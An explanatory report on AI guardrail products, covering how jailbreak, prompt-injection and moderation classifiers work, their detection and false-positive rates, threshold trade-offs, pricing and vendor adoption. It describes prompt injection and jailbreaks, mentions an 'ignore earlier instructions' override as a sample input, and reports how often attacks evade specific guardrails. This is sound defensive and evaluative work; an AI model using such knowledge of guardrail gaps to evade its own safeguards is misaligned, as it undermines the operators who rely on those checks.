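# AI guardrail products: how widely they are adopted and how robust they prove in tests

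## What is an AI guardrail, and what is it meant to stop?

An AI guardrail is software that checks the text going into or coming out of a large language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and most company chatbots) and can block it. The guardrail runs separately from the model it protects. Model developers, cloud companies, open-source projects and security firms all supply guardrails, some of them free. Companies that build products on language models use guardrails to stop those products from writing abuse, explaining how to make a weapon, giving away a customer's address or following instructions from a stranger's web page. Most guardrails are built around a guardrail classifier, a trained model that labels text as allowed or not allowed and is usually much smaller than the main model.

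### Guardrails and refusals

Language models also turn requests down with no guardrail in place. Developers train them to refuse certain things, and that training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. A guardrail leaves the weights alone. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey and test of guardrails against jailbreaks, describe them as external mechanisms that monitor and control a model's interactions. A company can therefore add one to a model that it rents and could never retrain. (The survey also takes in detectors that read the model's internal activity as it runs. Those need access to the model's internals, which a customer of a closed model doesn't have.)

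A user can rarely tell whether the guardrail or the model stopped a request, since both respond with some version of "Sorry, I can't help with that". But the difference matters when measuring a guardrail. Wang and colleagues count an attack on a protected system as successful only if the guardrail lets the exchange through and the model produces the harmful answer. A system can therefore withstand an attack that its guardrail missed completely, because the model refused.

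### The path of one request

Take a travel company with a customer-service chatbot, and a customer who types a request to move a booking to another day.

The customer's message goes first to the input filter. On Amazon's cloud, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the guardrail checks the message against every policy the company has switched on, running the checks in parallel to reduce delay. If the message triggers any policy, the customer gets a reply that the company wrote in advance, and the system discards the model's work on the request.

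If no guardrail is triggered, the main model receives the message, the company's standing instructions and perhaps some documents retrieved by a search, such as the fare rules. The model may answer straight away or propose an action, in this case a query to the booking database. Engineers call this a tool call, and they call a model that can act through tools an agent. The model then reads the result from the database before it writes its reply.

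A guardrail could run at each of these hand-overs. Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its service for building AI applications, lists four: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool checks work only for agents, and Microsoft still labels them a preview. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, which documents an open-source guardrail library, adds checks on retrieved documents and on the course of the conversation, but notes that input and output checks are the most common.

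The output filter comes last and checks the reply before the customer sees it. Its advantage over the input filter is that it can classify the answer itself instead of predicting the answer from the question. It adds delay because it has to wait for the model to write. Wang and colleagues found that the same detector always added more delay when checking outputs than when checking inputs.

The guardrail described so far has every check switched on, but developers can leave many of them off. AWS lets them check only the user's own words and skip the system instructions, the search results and the earlier conversation. A company has little need to screen its own instructions for abuse, but if it skips search results, a hostile sentence inside one reaches the model unchecked. According to Microsoft's documentation, an agent's guardrail fully replaces the guardrail of the underlying model, so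 if nobody configured a violence check for the agent's tool calls, none runs there, however strict the model's own settings are. Microsoft also allows a guardrail on a model to "annotate" a text, which means that the software records a detection but lets the text continue.

### Moderation, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Guardrail products do three main jobs, and the names for them are a mess.

Content moderation means finding harmful material, such as hate, sexual content and instructions for violence. The classifier should flag text for what it contains, whether it comes from the user or the model, and even if the user isn't trying to trick the model.

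A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its developer has forbidden. The user disguises the request, and a jailbreak detector is supposed to flag the attempt by recognizing either the forbidden request or the disguise itself.

A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its user or developer did not give. A third party often places the text in a document or web page, and the user is usually the victim. In the travel example, the injected text would be in a hotel's web page or an incoming email, and the customer would never see it.

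Simon Willison, the software developer who popularised the term "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). Suppliers have also blurred the two terms. Microsoft used to sell a check called "Jailbreak risk detection". Its documentation now describes the same check as a shield against user prompt *injection* attacks, although the software still labels the result "jailbreak". Microsoft calls injection by a third party a "document attack", which a separate shield covers. A buyer who chooses a product for its "prompt injection" protection may therefore get protection against a different attacker from the one they had in mind.

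A detector for one kind of attack often misses others. A moderation classifier is trained to recognise harmful content, but an injected instruction may contain none. A sentence asking for a file to be sent to a certain address reads like ordinary office prose, and only its origin makes it an attack. In 2025, Wang and colleagues tested 203 prompt injections on five guardrails meant to catch harmful requests and jailbreaks. Two of the five were versions of SelfDefend, a tool that several of the researchers had helped develop. Between 51% and 91% of the injections got through, depending on the guardrail. The products tested are now old.

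More recent results are similar. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), an independent comparison of 33 systems, also tested general language models as judges of whether a text is harmful. None of these models caught more than 69.2% of prompt injections, while PIGuard, a small detector built to find them, caught 92.1%. The comparison is a little unfair to the general models, as Waibl and colleagues acknowledge, because they were asked about harm, not injection. Still, a system that checks for harm will miss attacks that don't look harmful. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) reports that, in a test for agents that browse the web, Meta's moderation model Llama Guard 3 Vision scored only 2.7 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that were right. That paper proposes a rival detector, so its choice of test deserves some suspicion.

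Many products also filter personal data, for example by masking a phone number before it reaches the model, and off-topic requests, such as a customer asking the travel chatbot for tax advice.

### How testers measure errors

Two rates describe the guardrail alone.

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{hostile inputs that the guardrail flags}}{\text{all hostile inputs}}$$

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{harmless inputs that the guardrail flags}}{\text{all harmless inputs}}$$

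For an output filter, the same fractions apply to the model's answers. A third rate measures the outcome of attacks, usually on the whole system.

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{attack attempts that reach their goal}}{\text{all attack attempts}}$$

The tester decides what the "goal" is, and a result means little to a reader who doesn't know what the tester chose. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, an attack succeeded if GPT-4o, a general model they used as a judge, gave the system's answer the top harmfulness score of five.

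The same tests show that the attack success rate can differ from the share of attacks the guardrail misses. They used the original version of Llama Guard to screen inputs to two open models, Llama 3 (8B) and Vicuna (13B), and averaged the results over nine kinds of jailbreak.

| | Llama 3 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate with no guardrail | 23.7% | 64.9% |
| Share of attacks that Llama Guard missed | 70.4% | 80.2% |
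| Attack success rate with Llama Guard | 22.7% | 50.6% |

On Llama 3, the guardrail flagged only about 30% of the attacks and lowered the success rate by a single percentage point. Llama 3's own refusals did nearly all the work. A supplier could truthfully advertise that fewer than a quarter of attacks succeed against a system with this guardrail, and the number would say almost nothing about the guardrail. With Vicuna, which refuses less, more than half of the attacks succeeded. (The attacks on the two models were not all identical, since some methods tailor the prompt to the target, but the gap is far too large for that to be the whole story.)

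The same confusion arises with public test sets. Waibl and colleagues point out that well-known collections such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench test whether a *model* refuses. People sometimes run the prompts through a guardrail and report the result as its score, though many of those prompts were tuned against one model.

The false positive rate depends on which prompts count as harmless. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), a paper that tests its own guardrail alongside three established ones, reports rates between 0.1% and 2.2% on harmless prompts. Waibl and colleagues included harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak and counted any alarm on them as a false positive. Every dedicated jailbreak detector they compared had an average false positive rate above 25%. Such requests are presumably rare among a travel company's customers, so the lower range is the better guide to the rate it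 would see in everyday use.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the chatbot receives 100,000 requests a day, 100 of them hostile, and the guardrail has a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%. I chose the share of hostile requests for easy arithmetic, and real shares will vary a great deal between products.

It catches 80 of the hostile requests and misses 20. It also flags 2% of the 99,900 harmless ones, which is 1,998. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

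$$\frac{80}{80 + 1{,}998} \approx 3.8\%,$$

or about one in 26. The guardrail is wrong about only one harmless request in fifty, but there are 999 harmless requests for every hostile one.

Catching more hostile requests would barely improve the share of alarms that are correct. If the guardrail caught all 100 with the same false positive rate, just under 5% of its alarms would still be correct. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1%, the lowest figure in *GuardrailAgent*, would help far more, leaving about 100 false alarms and making 44% of all alarms correct. The share of requests that are hostile also matters. If it were 1%, ten times the share in the example, about 29% of the original guardrail's alarms would be correct.

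The effect of false alarms depends on how the company handles them. If the software blocks automatically, it refuses about 2,000 legitimate requests a day, and users may complain. If staff review the alarms, they read 26 for every attack they find. Either way, the company is under pressure to raise the guardrail's threshold (the score above which it blocks), which usually means missing more than 20 attacks. The 20 attacks already being missed may not all produce harmful answers, because the model may refuse some and an output filter may stop others. But an attacker whose first five attempts were blocked may get through on the sixth.

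### Adoption and measured robustness

Sales material and policy debates tend to confuse the adoption of guardrails with their robustness. Adoption is how many organisations or applications have a guardrail switched on. Robustness is how well a guardrail keeps detecting attacks when the attacker is trying to avoid detection. Testers measure robustness by trying to evade the guardrail themselves, which is harder than running through a list of known bad prompts because a real attacker can change the next attempt after seeing the last one fail.

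High adoption is weak evidence that a guardrail is robust, because customers often haven't chosen it, let alone compared it with other products under attack. Microsoft assigns a default guardrail to the models it sells through Foundry, and customers need its approval to turn the content filters off. Adoption counts can therefore include companies that have never looked at the settings, companies whose guardrails annotate content but never block it, and companies whose agents pass tool responses to the model unchecked. A detector can also perform well under attack but have few users because it is slow, expensive or new. Finding out whether a guardrail stops attackers requires testing it with attacks.

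## How do guardrail classifiers decide what to block?

A guardrail classifier takes in a text and puts out a label, usually by way of a number. Call the text $x$ and the number $s(x)$, its score. The guardrail compares the score with a threshold $t$ and blocks the text if

$$s(x) \ge t.$$

Training determines what a guardrail classifier's score measures, such as how closely a prompt resembles known jailbreaks. The company running the guardrail can often adjust the threshold for blocking without changing the classifier.

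Some filters don't use a trained classifier. They search for forbidden words, which a user can avoid by rephrasing, or they measure perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model. Wang and colleagues point out that perplexity only helps against attacks that append an unreadable string of characters. A jailbreak in fluent English has normal perplexity, and catching it takes a classifier trained on examples.

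### Small encoders trained on labelled prompts

Protect AI, a security company, and Meta both start from DeBERTa, a small open model from Microsoft. DeBERTa is an encoder, which means that it converts text into numbers reflecting the meaning and never writes any text itself. The developer adds a last layer with two outputs, $z_0$ for harmless and $z_1$ for hostile, and adjusts the weights on labelled prompts until the correct output tends to be the larger one. A standard formula turns the two outputs into a score between 0 and 1:

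$$s(x) = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_0} + e^{z_1}}$$

Meta's sample code picks whichever output is larger instead of using the score, which is equivalent to setting $t = 0.5$. A developer who copies the code also adopts that threshold, probably without noticing.

Protect AI trained version 2 of its detector on public data sets and on injections that it wrote with ideas from research papers, security competitions and users. According to Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, the detector labels an English prompt 0 for benign or 1 for injection, and it does not detect jailbreaks. The company advises against running it on a developer's own system instructions because it raises false alarms there. (Instructions to a model are, after all, what it learned to look for.)

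The results on that card also show how much a classifier depends on its training examples. The detector's accuracy was 99.93% on the evaluation set from its development, but 95.25% on 20,000 prompts from data sets that Protect AI hadn't trained it on. Nearly all the errors on those 20,000 prompts were false positives. The published precision and detection rate imply that the detector flagged about 9% of the harmless prompts among them.

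Meta's Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes. The larger has 86 million parameters and, according to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, takes 92 milliseconds to check a full-length input on an A100, a data-centre chip. The smaller has 22 million parameters and takes 19 milliseconds, but it does worse outside English. PromptLayer's *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* lists Protect AI's detector at 184 million parameters. Meta's count leaves out the table that converts word fragments into numbers, so the products are closer in size than these counts suggest.

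Meta trained both models on ordinary web text, user prompts, known attacks, synthetic injections and attacks that testers had used against earlier versions. It also penalised extreme outputs on harmless prompts, which makes a model less likely to memorise the harmless examples and so reduces false alarms on unfamiliar text.

Each Meta model accepts at most 512 tokens (word fragments), a little under 400 English words. Meta advises developers to cut longer texts into segments and check each one, but each added segment raises the chance of a false alarm. If the false positive rate is 1% per segment and errors are independent, a harmless document of 20 segments has a $1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$ chance of triggering at least one alarm. Protect AI's sample code instead cuts the text off at 512 tokens, so the model doesn't check anything after that point.

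Meta defines a malicious prompt narrowly, as an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work. The first Prompt Guard also had a label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it because it found the objective "too broad to be useful". An injected request to send a file somewhere therefore falls outside Meta's definition if it doesn't tell the model to ignore anything.

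### A random forest over embeddings

NVIDIA's jailbreak detector uses two models. An embedding model turns the prompt into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A random forest, a much older kind of classifier, then uses the list to label the prompt as a jailbreak or not.

Each decision tree in the forest applies a series of yes-or-no tests to individual numbers in the list (is number 212 above 0.3?) and then votes. Each tree trains on a different random sample of the examples, so the trees make different mistakes and their combined vote is more reliable than any single tree's.

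Galinkin and Sablotny built the detector at NVIDIA and describe it in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (2024). They gathered 17,085 prompts, 1,580 of them jailbreaks, and trained on 80% of the collection. They settled on a random forest of 100 decision trees, each applying at most 20 tests to a prompt. They also tried comparing each new prompt with stored examples, as some open-source tools do. The best version of this method missed fewer jailbreaks than the random forest (12% against 22%) but flagged more than three times as many harmless prompts.

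The design needs little computing power. NVIDIA's *Support Matrix* lists a size of 527 megabytes, and neither part needs a graphics chip, though the embedding model can use one. Galinkin and Sablotny didn't measure speed. The embedding model accepts up to 8,192 tokens, far more than Prompt Guard, but it summarises the whole text in a single list of numbers, so a short hostile passage in a long document may barely change that list.

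The product's training data is hard to establish. NVIDIA's *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect* cites the paper and gives an identical test result, but two of the three training data sets it lists do not appear in the paper, and it omits the paper's largest data set. NVIDIA's *NemoGuard JailbreakDetect* (2025), the catalogue entry for version 1.10.1, now carries a notice that support has ended.

### Language models fine-tuned on a list of harms

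Content moderators are usually much larger. *RePolicy* (2026), a paper on safeguards for agents, lists Meta's Llama Guard 4 at 12 billion parameters and IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 at 8 billion. Google's ShieldGemma comes in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion, according to the documentation for *BELLS-O (BELLS Operational)*, guardrail-testing software from the French AI safety centre CeSIA. The extra size presumably helps because harm depends on meaning and context, since a question about fertiliser, for example, can come from a gardener or a bomb-maker.

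These models began as ordinary language models, which write text by predicting one token after another. The developer fine-tunes the model to read a message or conversation and respond with one word from a fixed set, such as "safe" or "unsafe" for Llama Guard. The software can use that word as the verdict, or use the probability the model assigned to "unsafe" as $s(x)$. These models run more slowly than a small encoder, but generating one word takes far less time than generating a page of reasoning.

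IBM made an earlier version, *Granite Guardian 3.1 8B*, by training its own 8-billion-parameter chat model on human annotations and synthetic data that drew on internal red-teaming. NVIDIA (2025) built one of its guardrail models from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B by training only a small number of weights, which takes less compute than training the whole model.

Developers traditionally train a guardrail classifier on thousands of examples labeled under a written policy, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). The classifier isn't given the policy itself, so it has to infer the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common. If the company changes its policy on medical advice, for example, it needs new labels and has to retrain the classifier. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls Llama Guard and ShieldGemma "prebaked" because they come with their own definitions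 of unsafe content.

Granite Guardian is more flexible because developers can add their own criteria in plain language to its built-in ones for jailbreaks, profanity and other risks. Mozilla.ai's documentation, *GraniteGuardian*, describes an optional, slower reasoning mode and a check on whether an answer is faithful to the documents the system retrieved. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* presents Granite Guardian's training on made-up answers as unusual among guardrail models. For the travel company, the faithfulness check could catch a chatbot that invents a refund rule, which neither a jailbreak detector nor a list of harms would cover.

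### Models that read a written policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and the text to check, then writes out its reasoning and a verdict. The travel company could write a half-page policy forbidding advice on dodging visa rules, add a few examples of allowed and forbidden text, and revise the policy the same afternoon without retraining the model.

The policy works best when it includes instructions, definitions, criteria and short borderline examples. OpenAI's early testing suggests a length of 400 to 600 tokens, though the model can handle policies of around 10,000. Checking several policies at once causes "small but meaningful" losses in accuracy.

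OpenAI developed the method in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. The company gave the model policies and texts to label, and rewarded it when its labels matched those of human experts. This training teaches the model how to apply a policy, whereas a traditional classifier learns from texts already labeled under one.

Classifiers that reason from a written policy need more computing power. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active at a time, and the smaller version has 21 billion, with 3.6 billion active. Developers can choose low, medium or high reasoning effort, but more reasoning takes longer. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate. A company with a stable policy and plenty of labelled data therefore has little reason to switch. This approach makes more sense for a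 new rule, or one so specific that nobody has collected examples.

gpt-oss-safeguard also has no threshold to adjust. According to Mozilla.ai's page on the model, it produces a verdict without a calibrated probability. A developer who wants fewer false positives has to rewrite the policy and test it again. OpenAI's guide does show an output format with a confidence label such as "high", but the model generates that label as text, so it isn't a measured probability.

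Smaller models can work in a similar way. *SafePyramid* (2026), which tests guardrails that receive their rules at run time, includes DynaGuard-8B. This model takes a numbered list of rules and a transcript, and ends its output with PASS or FAIL. *LPG* (2026) tries to reduce the delay caused by written reasoning by replacing most of it with calculations inside the model.

### A general model used as a judge

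A developer can also ask an ordinary language model, instead of a specialised classifier, whether a text is harmful. *RePolicy* tested this by having models including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro judge records of what agents had done, without fine-tuning them for the task.

The judge needs no training data, and the developer can change the question at will. But every check requires another call to a large model, and the result depends on the question. Waibl and colleagues found that the general models they tested missed many prompt injections when asked about harm. Galinkin and Sablotny found in 2024 that gpt-3.5-turbo flagged 72% of the harmless prompts in one collection, but this older result deserves less weight because the model is several generations behind the ones in *RePolicy*.

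It isn't clear how much specialised training helps. In OpenAI's own tests, gpt-oss-safeguard beat the much larger gpt-5-thinking at applying several policies at once, while gpt-5-thinking did slightly better on ToxicChat, a public collection of chatbot prompts.

### One harmful request, two verdicts

Suppose a customer politely asks the travel chatbot how to build a bomb, without using role-play, disguised text or an order to forget earlier instructions. The company sends the request through Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4.

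Two guardrail classifiers can give different verdicts on the same request and both be correct, because they check for different things. If a customer asks how to build a bomb, Prompt Guard should label the request benign, because Meta trained it to detect attempts to override instructions and the customer has made none. Llama Guard should label the request unsafe, because it screens for harmful content, including requests for bomb-making instructions.

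If a customer tells a chatbot to disregard its instructions and write a limerick about airport food, Prompt Guard should flag the message and Llama Guard should let it through. In Meta's own usage example, Prompt Guard labels a four-word order to ignore earlier instructions as malicious, even though the order contains nothing harmful.

The injection detector also has to screen web pages and search results, so if it flagged the bomb request for its topic, it would also block many harmless pages that discuss bombs, such as a museum's page on the Blitz. The main model may well refuse the bomb request even if the detector lets it through, since nothing in the request is disguised.

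Real detectors don't always keep these tasks separate. A classifier learns whatever distinguishes its two sets of examples. If most of the attacks in the training data ask for something dangerous and few of the harmless prompts mention danger, the topic itself helps distinguish them. The detector may then flag the bomb request because of its topic, which its developer never intended, and a test made up of such requests would count that as a correct detection.

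### Moving the threshold

This example again assumes that the travel company receives 100,000 requests a day, 100 of them hostile. The numbers below are illustrative, and the middle row uses the same rates as the earlier calculation.

| Threshold $t$ | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95 | 5 | 9,990 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 1,998 |
| 0.9 | 55 | 45 | 200 |

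Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 catches 25 more attacks and blocks about 1,800 more harmless requests, or 72 for each extra attack caught. Lowering it again to 0.2 catches another 15 attacks and blocks 7,992 more harmless requests, or 533 for each. The second step only makes sense if letting one attack through is worse than blocking 533 harmless requests. That may be true if the attack would produce a bomb recipe, but surely not if it would only produce a harmless poem.

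If the score were a true probability that the request is hostile, the company could calculate the best threshold. Let $C_m$ be the cost of a missed attack and $C_f$ the cost of a false positive. Blocking is worthwhile when $s(x)\,C_m \ge (1 - s(x))\,C_f$, which gives

$$t = \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}.$$

A classifier's score is rarely the actual probability that a request is an attack. About 9% of the prompts in Galinkin and Sablotny's collection were jailbreaks, compared with 0.1% hostile requests in the travel example, and a classifier trained on data with a high share of attacks will tend to overstate the risk in ordinary traffic. In the table, 255 requests score 0.9 or more, but only 55 of them, about 22%, are attacks. The company has to choose its threshold by testing on traffic like its own.

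Classifiers with similar summary scores can detect very different shares of attacks when the threshold is set to keep false positives low. One common summary score is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. On Meta's private English test, AUC rose only from 0.987 for the first Prompt Guard to 0.998 for the larger version 2 model, but the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate rose from 21.2% to 97.5%. The first version evidently scored a small group of harmless prompts higher than most of the attacks.

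Raising the threshold $t$ doesn't always reduce false positives to a tolerable level. In Galinkin and Sablotny's tests, two older injection detectors with thresholds of 0.98 and 0.9 still flagged 72% and 67% of the harmless prompts. Those prompts had scores close to 1, which left little room to raise $t$ further.

The trade-off also changes with the kind of text. Galinkin and Sablotny ran two versions of their random forest on three collections of prompts. One version used an embedding model from the data company Snowflake, and the other used one from NVIDIA.

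| Collection | Snowflake: harmless prompts flagged | Snowflake: jailbreaks missed | NVIDIA: harmless prompts flagged | NVIDIA: jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own test set | 0.9% | 21.9% | 0.9% | 23.8% |
| ToxicChat | 0.2% | 81.3% | 4.6% | 29.7% |
| JailbreakHub | 0.4% | 4.4% | 14.3% | 0.3% |

The two versions perform similarly on their own test set. But on ToxicChat, the Snowflake version missed four in five jailbreaks, and on JailbreakHub, the NVIDIA version flagged one in seven harmless prompts. A company that chose either version based on the first row would not have known about these errors. The low miss rates on JailbreakHub should also be treated with some caution because, according to the paper, that collection and most of the training data come from the same earlier work.

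### What frameworks add

A framework such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails runs several checks and combines their results. NeMo Guardrails can use the random forest as one check. *NVIDIA NemoGuard NIMs*, a personal wiki page, lists separate NVIDIA models for detecting harmful content and for keeping conversations on the developer's chosen topics. The open-source framework LLM Guard includes Protect AI's injection detector as one of its scanners.

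Guardrail frameworks have to turn different kinds of classifier output into a decision to block or allow. The sample score for a harmless greeting is 0.001 in Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, while NVIDIA's jailbreak detector gives a harmless test message −0.99, so the same threshold can't work for both. Other classifiers answer in words, and the framework needs a rule for answers it can't interpret. Mozilla.ai's software blocks the text if it can't find a verdict in gpt-oss-safeguard's answer. That is safer against attackers, but a formatting error can then leave a customer without a reply.

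The simplest way to combine checks is to block a text if any one of them flags it. That catches more attacks, but it also adds up the false positives. Three checks with a false positive rate of 2% each, making independent errors, together flag

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^3 \approx 5.9\%$$

of harmless requests. For the travel company, that means nearly 5,900 a day instead of about 2,000.

A framework can also run a fast check first, send only the texts it flags to a slower check, and block only what both flag. OpenAI does something similar for biology and self-harm, where small classifiers select the texts that Safety Reasoner reviews. Suppose the fast check flags 95% of attacks and 10% of harmless requests, and the slow check confirms 90% of the flagged attacks and 5% of the flagged harmless requests. Together they catch 85.5% of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.5%, and the slow model processes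 only about a tenth of the traffic. If the fast check takes 20 milliseconds and the slow one takes a second, the average delay is about 120 milliseconds.

An attack that the fast check misses never reaches the slow one, so developers set the fast check's threshold low. Even with this arrangement, OpenAI has used as much as 16% of its total computing power on safety reasoning in some recent launches. It sometimes runs Safety Reasoner while the user is receiving the answer and intervenes if something unsafe is found. This removes the wait, but the user may already have read part of the answer.

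A second detector adds more protection when it makes different mistakes from the first. Two detectors that each catch 80% of attacks will together catch 96% if their misses are unrelated, but only 80% if they miss the same attacks. Real products probably fall between the two, partly because they share training data. Protect AI and NVIDIA, for example, both list the same public collection of about 1,300 labelled prompts among the training sources for their detectors.

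## Who supplies guardrails, and how widely are they used?

A company can download a guardrail for free, rent one from its cloud provider, or buy one from a security firm. The model it uses may already have one running in front of it. Most of these options are less than four years old.

So many suppliers now offer guardrails that they may have become a commodity, a product that buyers can get from almost anyone on much the same terms. Suppliers now normally include guardrails in larger products instead of selling them separately, and developers can easily switch their software from one guardrail to another. But the replacement may catch different attacks, and prices range from nothing to more than the cost of a cheap language model.

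### From one free service to dozens of suppliers

In August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI gave developers who used its models a free moderation service that labelled text for hate, violence and similar content. NVIDIA released its NeMo Guardrails toolkit as open source in April 2023. A month later, Microsoft opened a public preview of Azure AI Content Safety, which cost $0.75 per 1,000 text records according to Zarfati's *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety* (2023).

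In December 2023, Meta published the first Llama Guard, a moderation classifier that companies could run on their own machines. Amazon made Bedrock Guardrails generally available in April 2024, and Google Cloud had added Model Armor by early 2025. Start-ups such as Lakera, Protect AI and CalypsoAI also sold guardrails over the same period.

The testing software from Waibl and colleagues now connects to about 30 guardrails. Those with downloadable weights come from OpenAI, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, IBM, Alibaba's Qwen team, academic groups and GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Mistral, xAI, Lakera and several others offer hosted services, which check text on the supplier's computers.

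### Swapping one guardrail for another

With nearly every guardrail, the application sends a text and gets back a verdict. Waibl and colleagues wrote a small adapter for each product so that all of them return true or false for each kind of harm. A developer who uses an interface like this can switch suppliers by changing a line or two of code.

The cloud companies also offer guardrails that work with other companies' models. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits* (2025), developers can apply an Amazon guardrail to models they host themselves or get from another company. Google Cloud's *Model Armor* describes the same option and lists OpenAI's and Anthropic's models among those covered.

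A common format loses some information. Mozilla.ai maintains a library that gives many guardrails one interface. According to its page on *Bedrock Guardrails*, Amazon's service returns an action instead of a risk probability. A company that had tuned a threshold for another detector's 0-to-1 scores would have no score to tune after switching to Amazon. The library keeps Amazon's detailed results in a separate field, but a developer who relies on that field is again writing code for one supplier.

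The larger obstacle is that guardrails with the same interface catch different things. If the travel company replaced Prompt Guard with Llama Guard, its software would keep running without an error message, but it would lose its check for attempts to override instructions. The company would have to measure detection and false positives again on its own traffic, which takes far longer than changing a line of code.

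### What guardrails cost

The price list in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* includes an example that suits the travel company, in which customers send a support chatbot messages averaging 200 characters and get replies of 1,500. Amazon charges per text unit of up to 1,000 characters, so each exchange counts as three units, one for the message and two for the reply. Microsoft's *Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane* describes the same counting method but calls the units "text records".

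At 100,000 exchanges a day, checking both messages and replies would cost roughly this much:

| Guardrail | Price | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety, one check | $0.38 per 1,000 records | $114 |
| Amazon Bedrock, content filters and denied topics | $0.15 per 1,000 units for each | $90 |
| Amazon Bedrock, content filters only | $0.15 per 1,000 units | $45 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, hosted by Amazon | $0.07 per million tokens in, $0.20 out | about $18 |
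| Google Model Armor | $0.10 per million tokens | about $4 |

The last two rows are estimates based on four characters per token. The gpt-oss-safeguard estimate also includes a 500-token policy and 200 tokens of reasoning for each check, and longer reasoning would raise the cost. The Azure price comes from Turbo360, which sells software for managing Azure costs. Microsoft's own prices vary with the customer's agreement.

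Prices have fallen sharply. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced cuts of 80% for content filters and 85% for denied topics, which implies earlier prices of $0.75 and $1.00 per 1,000 units. Microsoft also charged $0.75 at its launch, and its price has since halved, if Turbo360 is right.

Whether that is close to zero depends on the model behind the guardrail. Suppose the travel company also sends 1,000 tokens of instructions and fare rules with each message. At Amazon's list prices, the exchanges would cost about $878 a day with Claude Sonnet 5, and Amazon's two filters would add about a tenth to the bill. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a much cheaper model, the exchanges would cost about $73 a day, less than the $90 for the filters. A company that has worked hard to cut its model costs may well notice the cost of the filters.

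Google and Microsoft both have free tiers, but these suit trials and very small products. Google's 2 million free tokens a month would last the travel company a little over an hour. Microsoft's 5,000 free records would last 24 minutes, and Microsoft would then stop the service until the next month.

Open models are free to download, but the company has to run them itself. The larger Prompt Guard 2 takes up to 92 milliseconds per input on a data-centre chip, so checking 100,000 customer messages a day would take at most about 2.6 hours of chip time. The company would probably spend more on the salary of the person who keeps the model running than on the chip time.

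### Guardrails inside larger products

Many customers don't pay separately for guardrails. Google Cloud includes Model Armor in its Gemini Enterprise subscriptions, and subscribers to the higher tiers of its Security Command Center can use it to check 3 billion tokens a month. The travel company would use about 1.3 billion, so it would pay nothing extra with one of those subscriptions. Microsoft now sells its service as part of Foundry Control Plane, a set of tools for managing AI applications.

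Guardrails also come with AI gateways, programs that pass requests between a company's applications and the models they use. *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, a page in the documentation for the AISIX gateway, explains how to switch on Microsoft's filter. AISIX blocks flagged text by default. It also blocks the request if Microsoft's service fails or takes too long, which protects against attackers but lets a fault at Microsoft stop the customer's chatbot from working.

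Since 2024, security companies have bought several of the best-known guardrail start-ups. The table gives the month in which each buyer announced its deal.

| Start-up | Buyer | Buyer's established business | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | Network equipment | August 2024 |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | Firewalls and security software | April 2025 |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | Protection for laptops and servers | August 2025 |
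| CalypsoAI | F5 | Managing and protecting web traffic | September 2025 |
| Lakera | Check Point | Firewalls and security software | September 2025 |

These buyers already had many corporate customers, and they can now add a guardrail to an existing contract. Customers seem to like this. In Check Point's *Securing the AI Transformation* (2026), a survey report, 37% of respondents said their main plan for AI security spending was to consolidate around vendors they already used, while 20% planned to buy specialised tools. Check Point is one of those established vendors, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

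The purchases are some evidence against the idea that guardrails are a pure commodity, since any of these buyers could have downloaded Llama Guard for free. But the purchases don't show whether the buyers judged the paid products to be better or wanted the start-ups' staff, customers and collections of real attacks more than the classifiers.

### Filters that are on by default

Some customers get guardrails by default, without asking for them. Microsoft's *Default safety policies* covers the OpenAI models that Microsoft sells through Azure, except Whisper, which transcribes speech. Filters for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm run on both prompts and answers. They block text rated medium or high in severity and allow text rated low. When they block text, the application gets an error message instead of an answer.

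Microsoft has added jailbreak detection to the checks that Azure OpenAI Service runs by default. An older documentation page, *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, lists it as optional and off unless the customer turned it on. Every customer who kept the standard settings therefore gained a jailbreak detector without buying one, and some may not have noticed.

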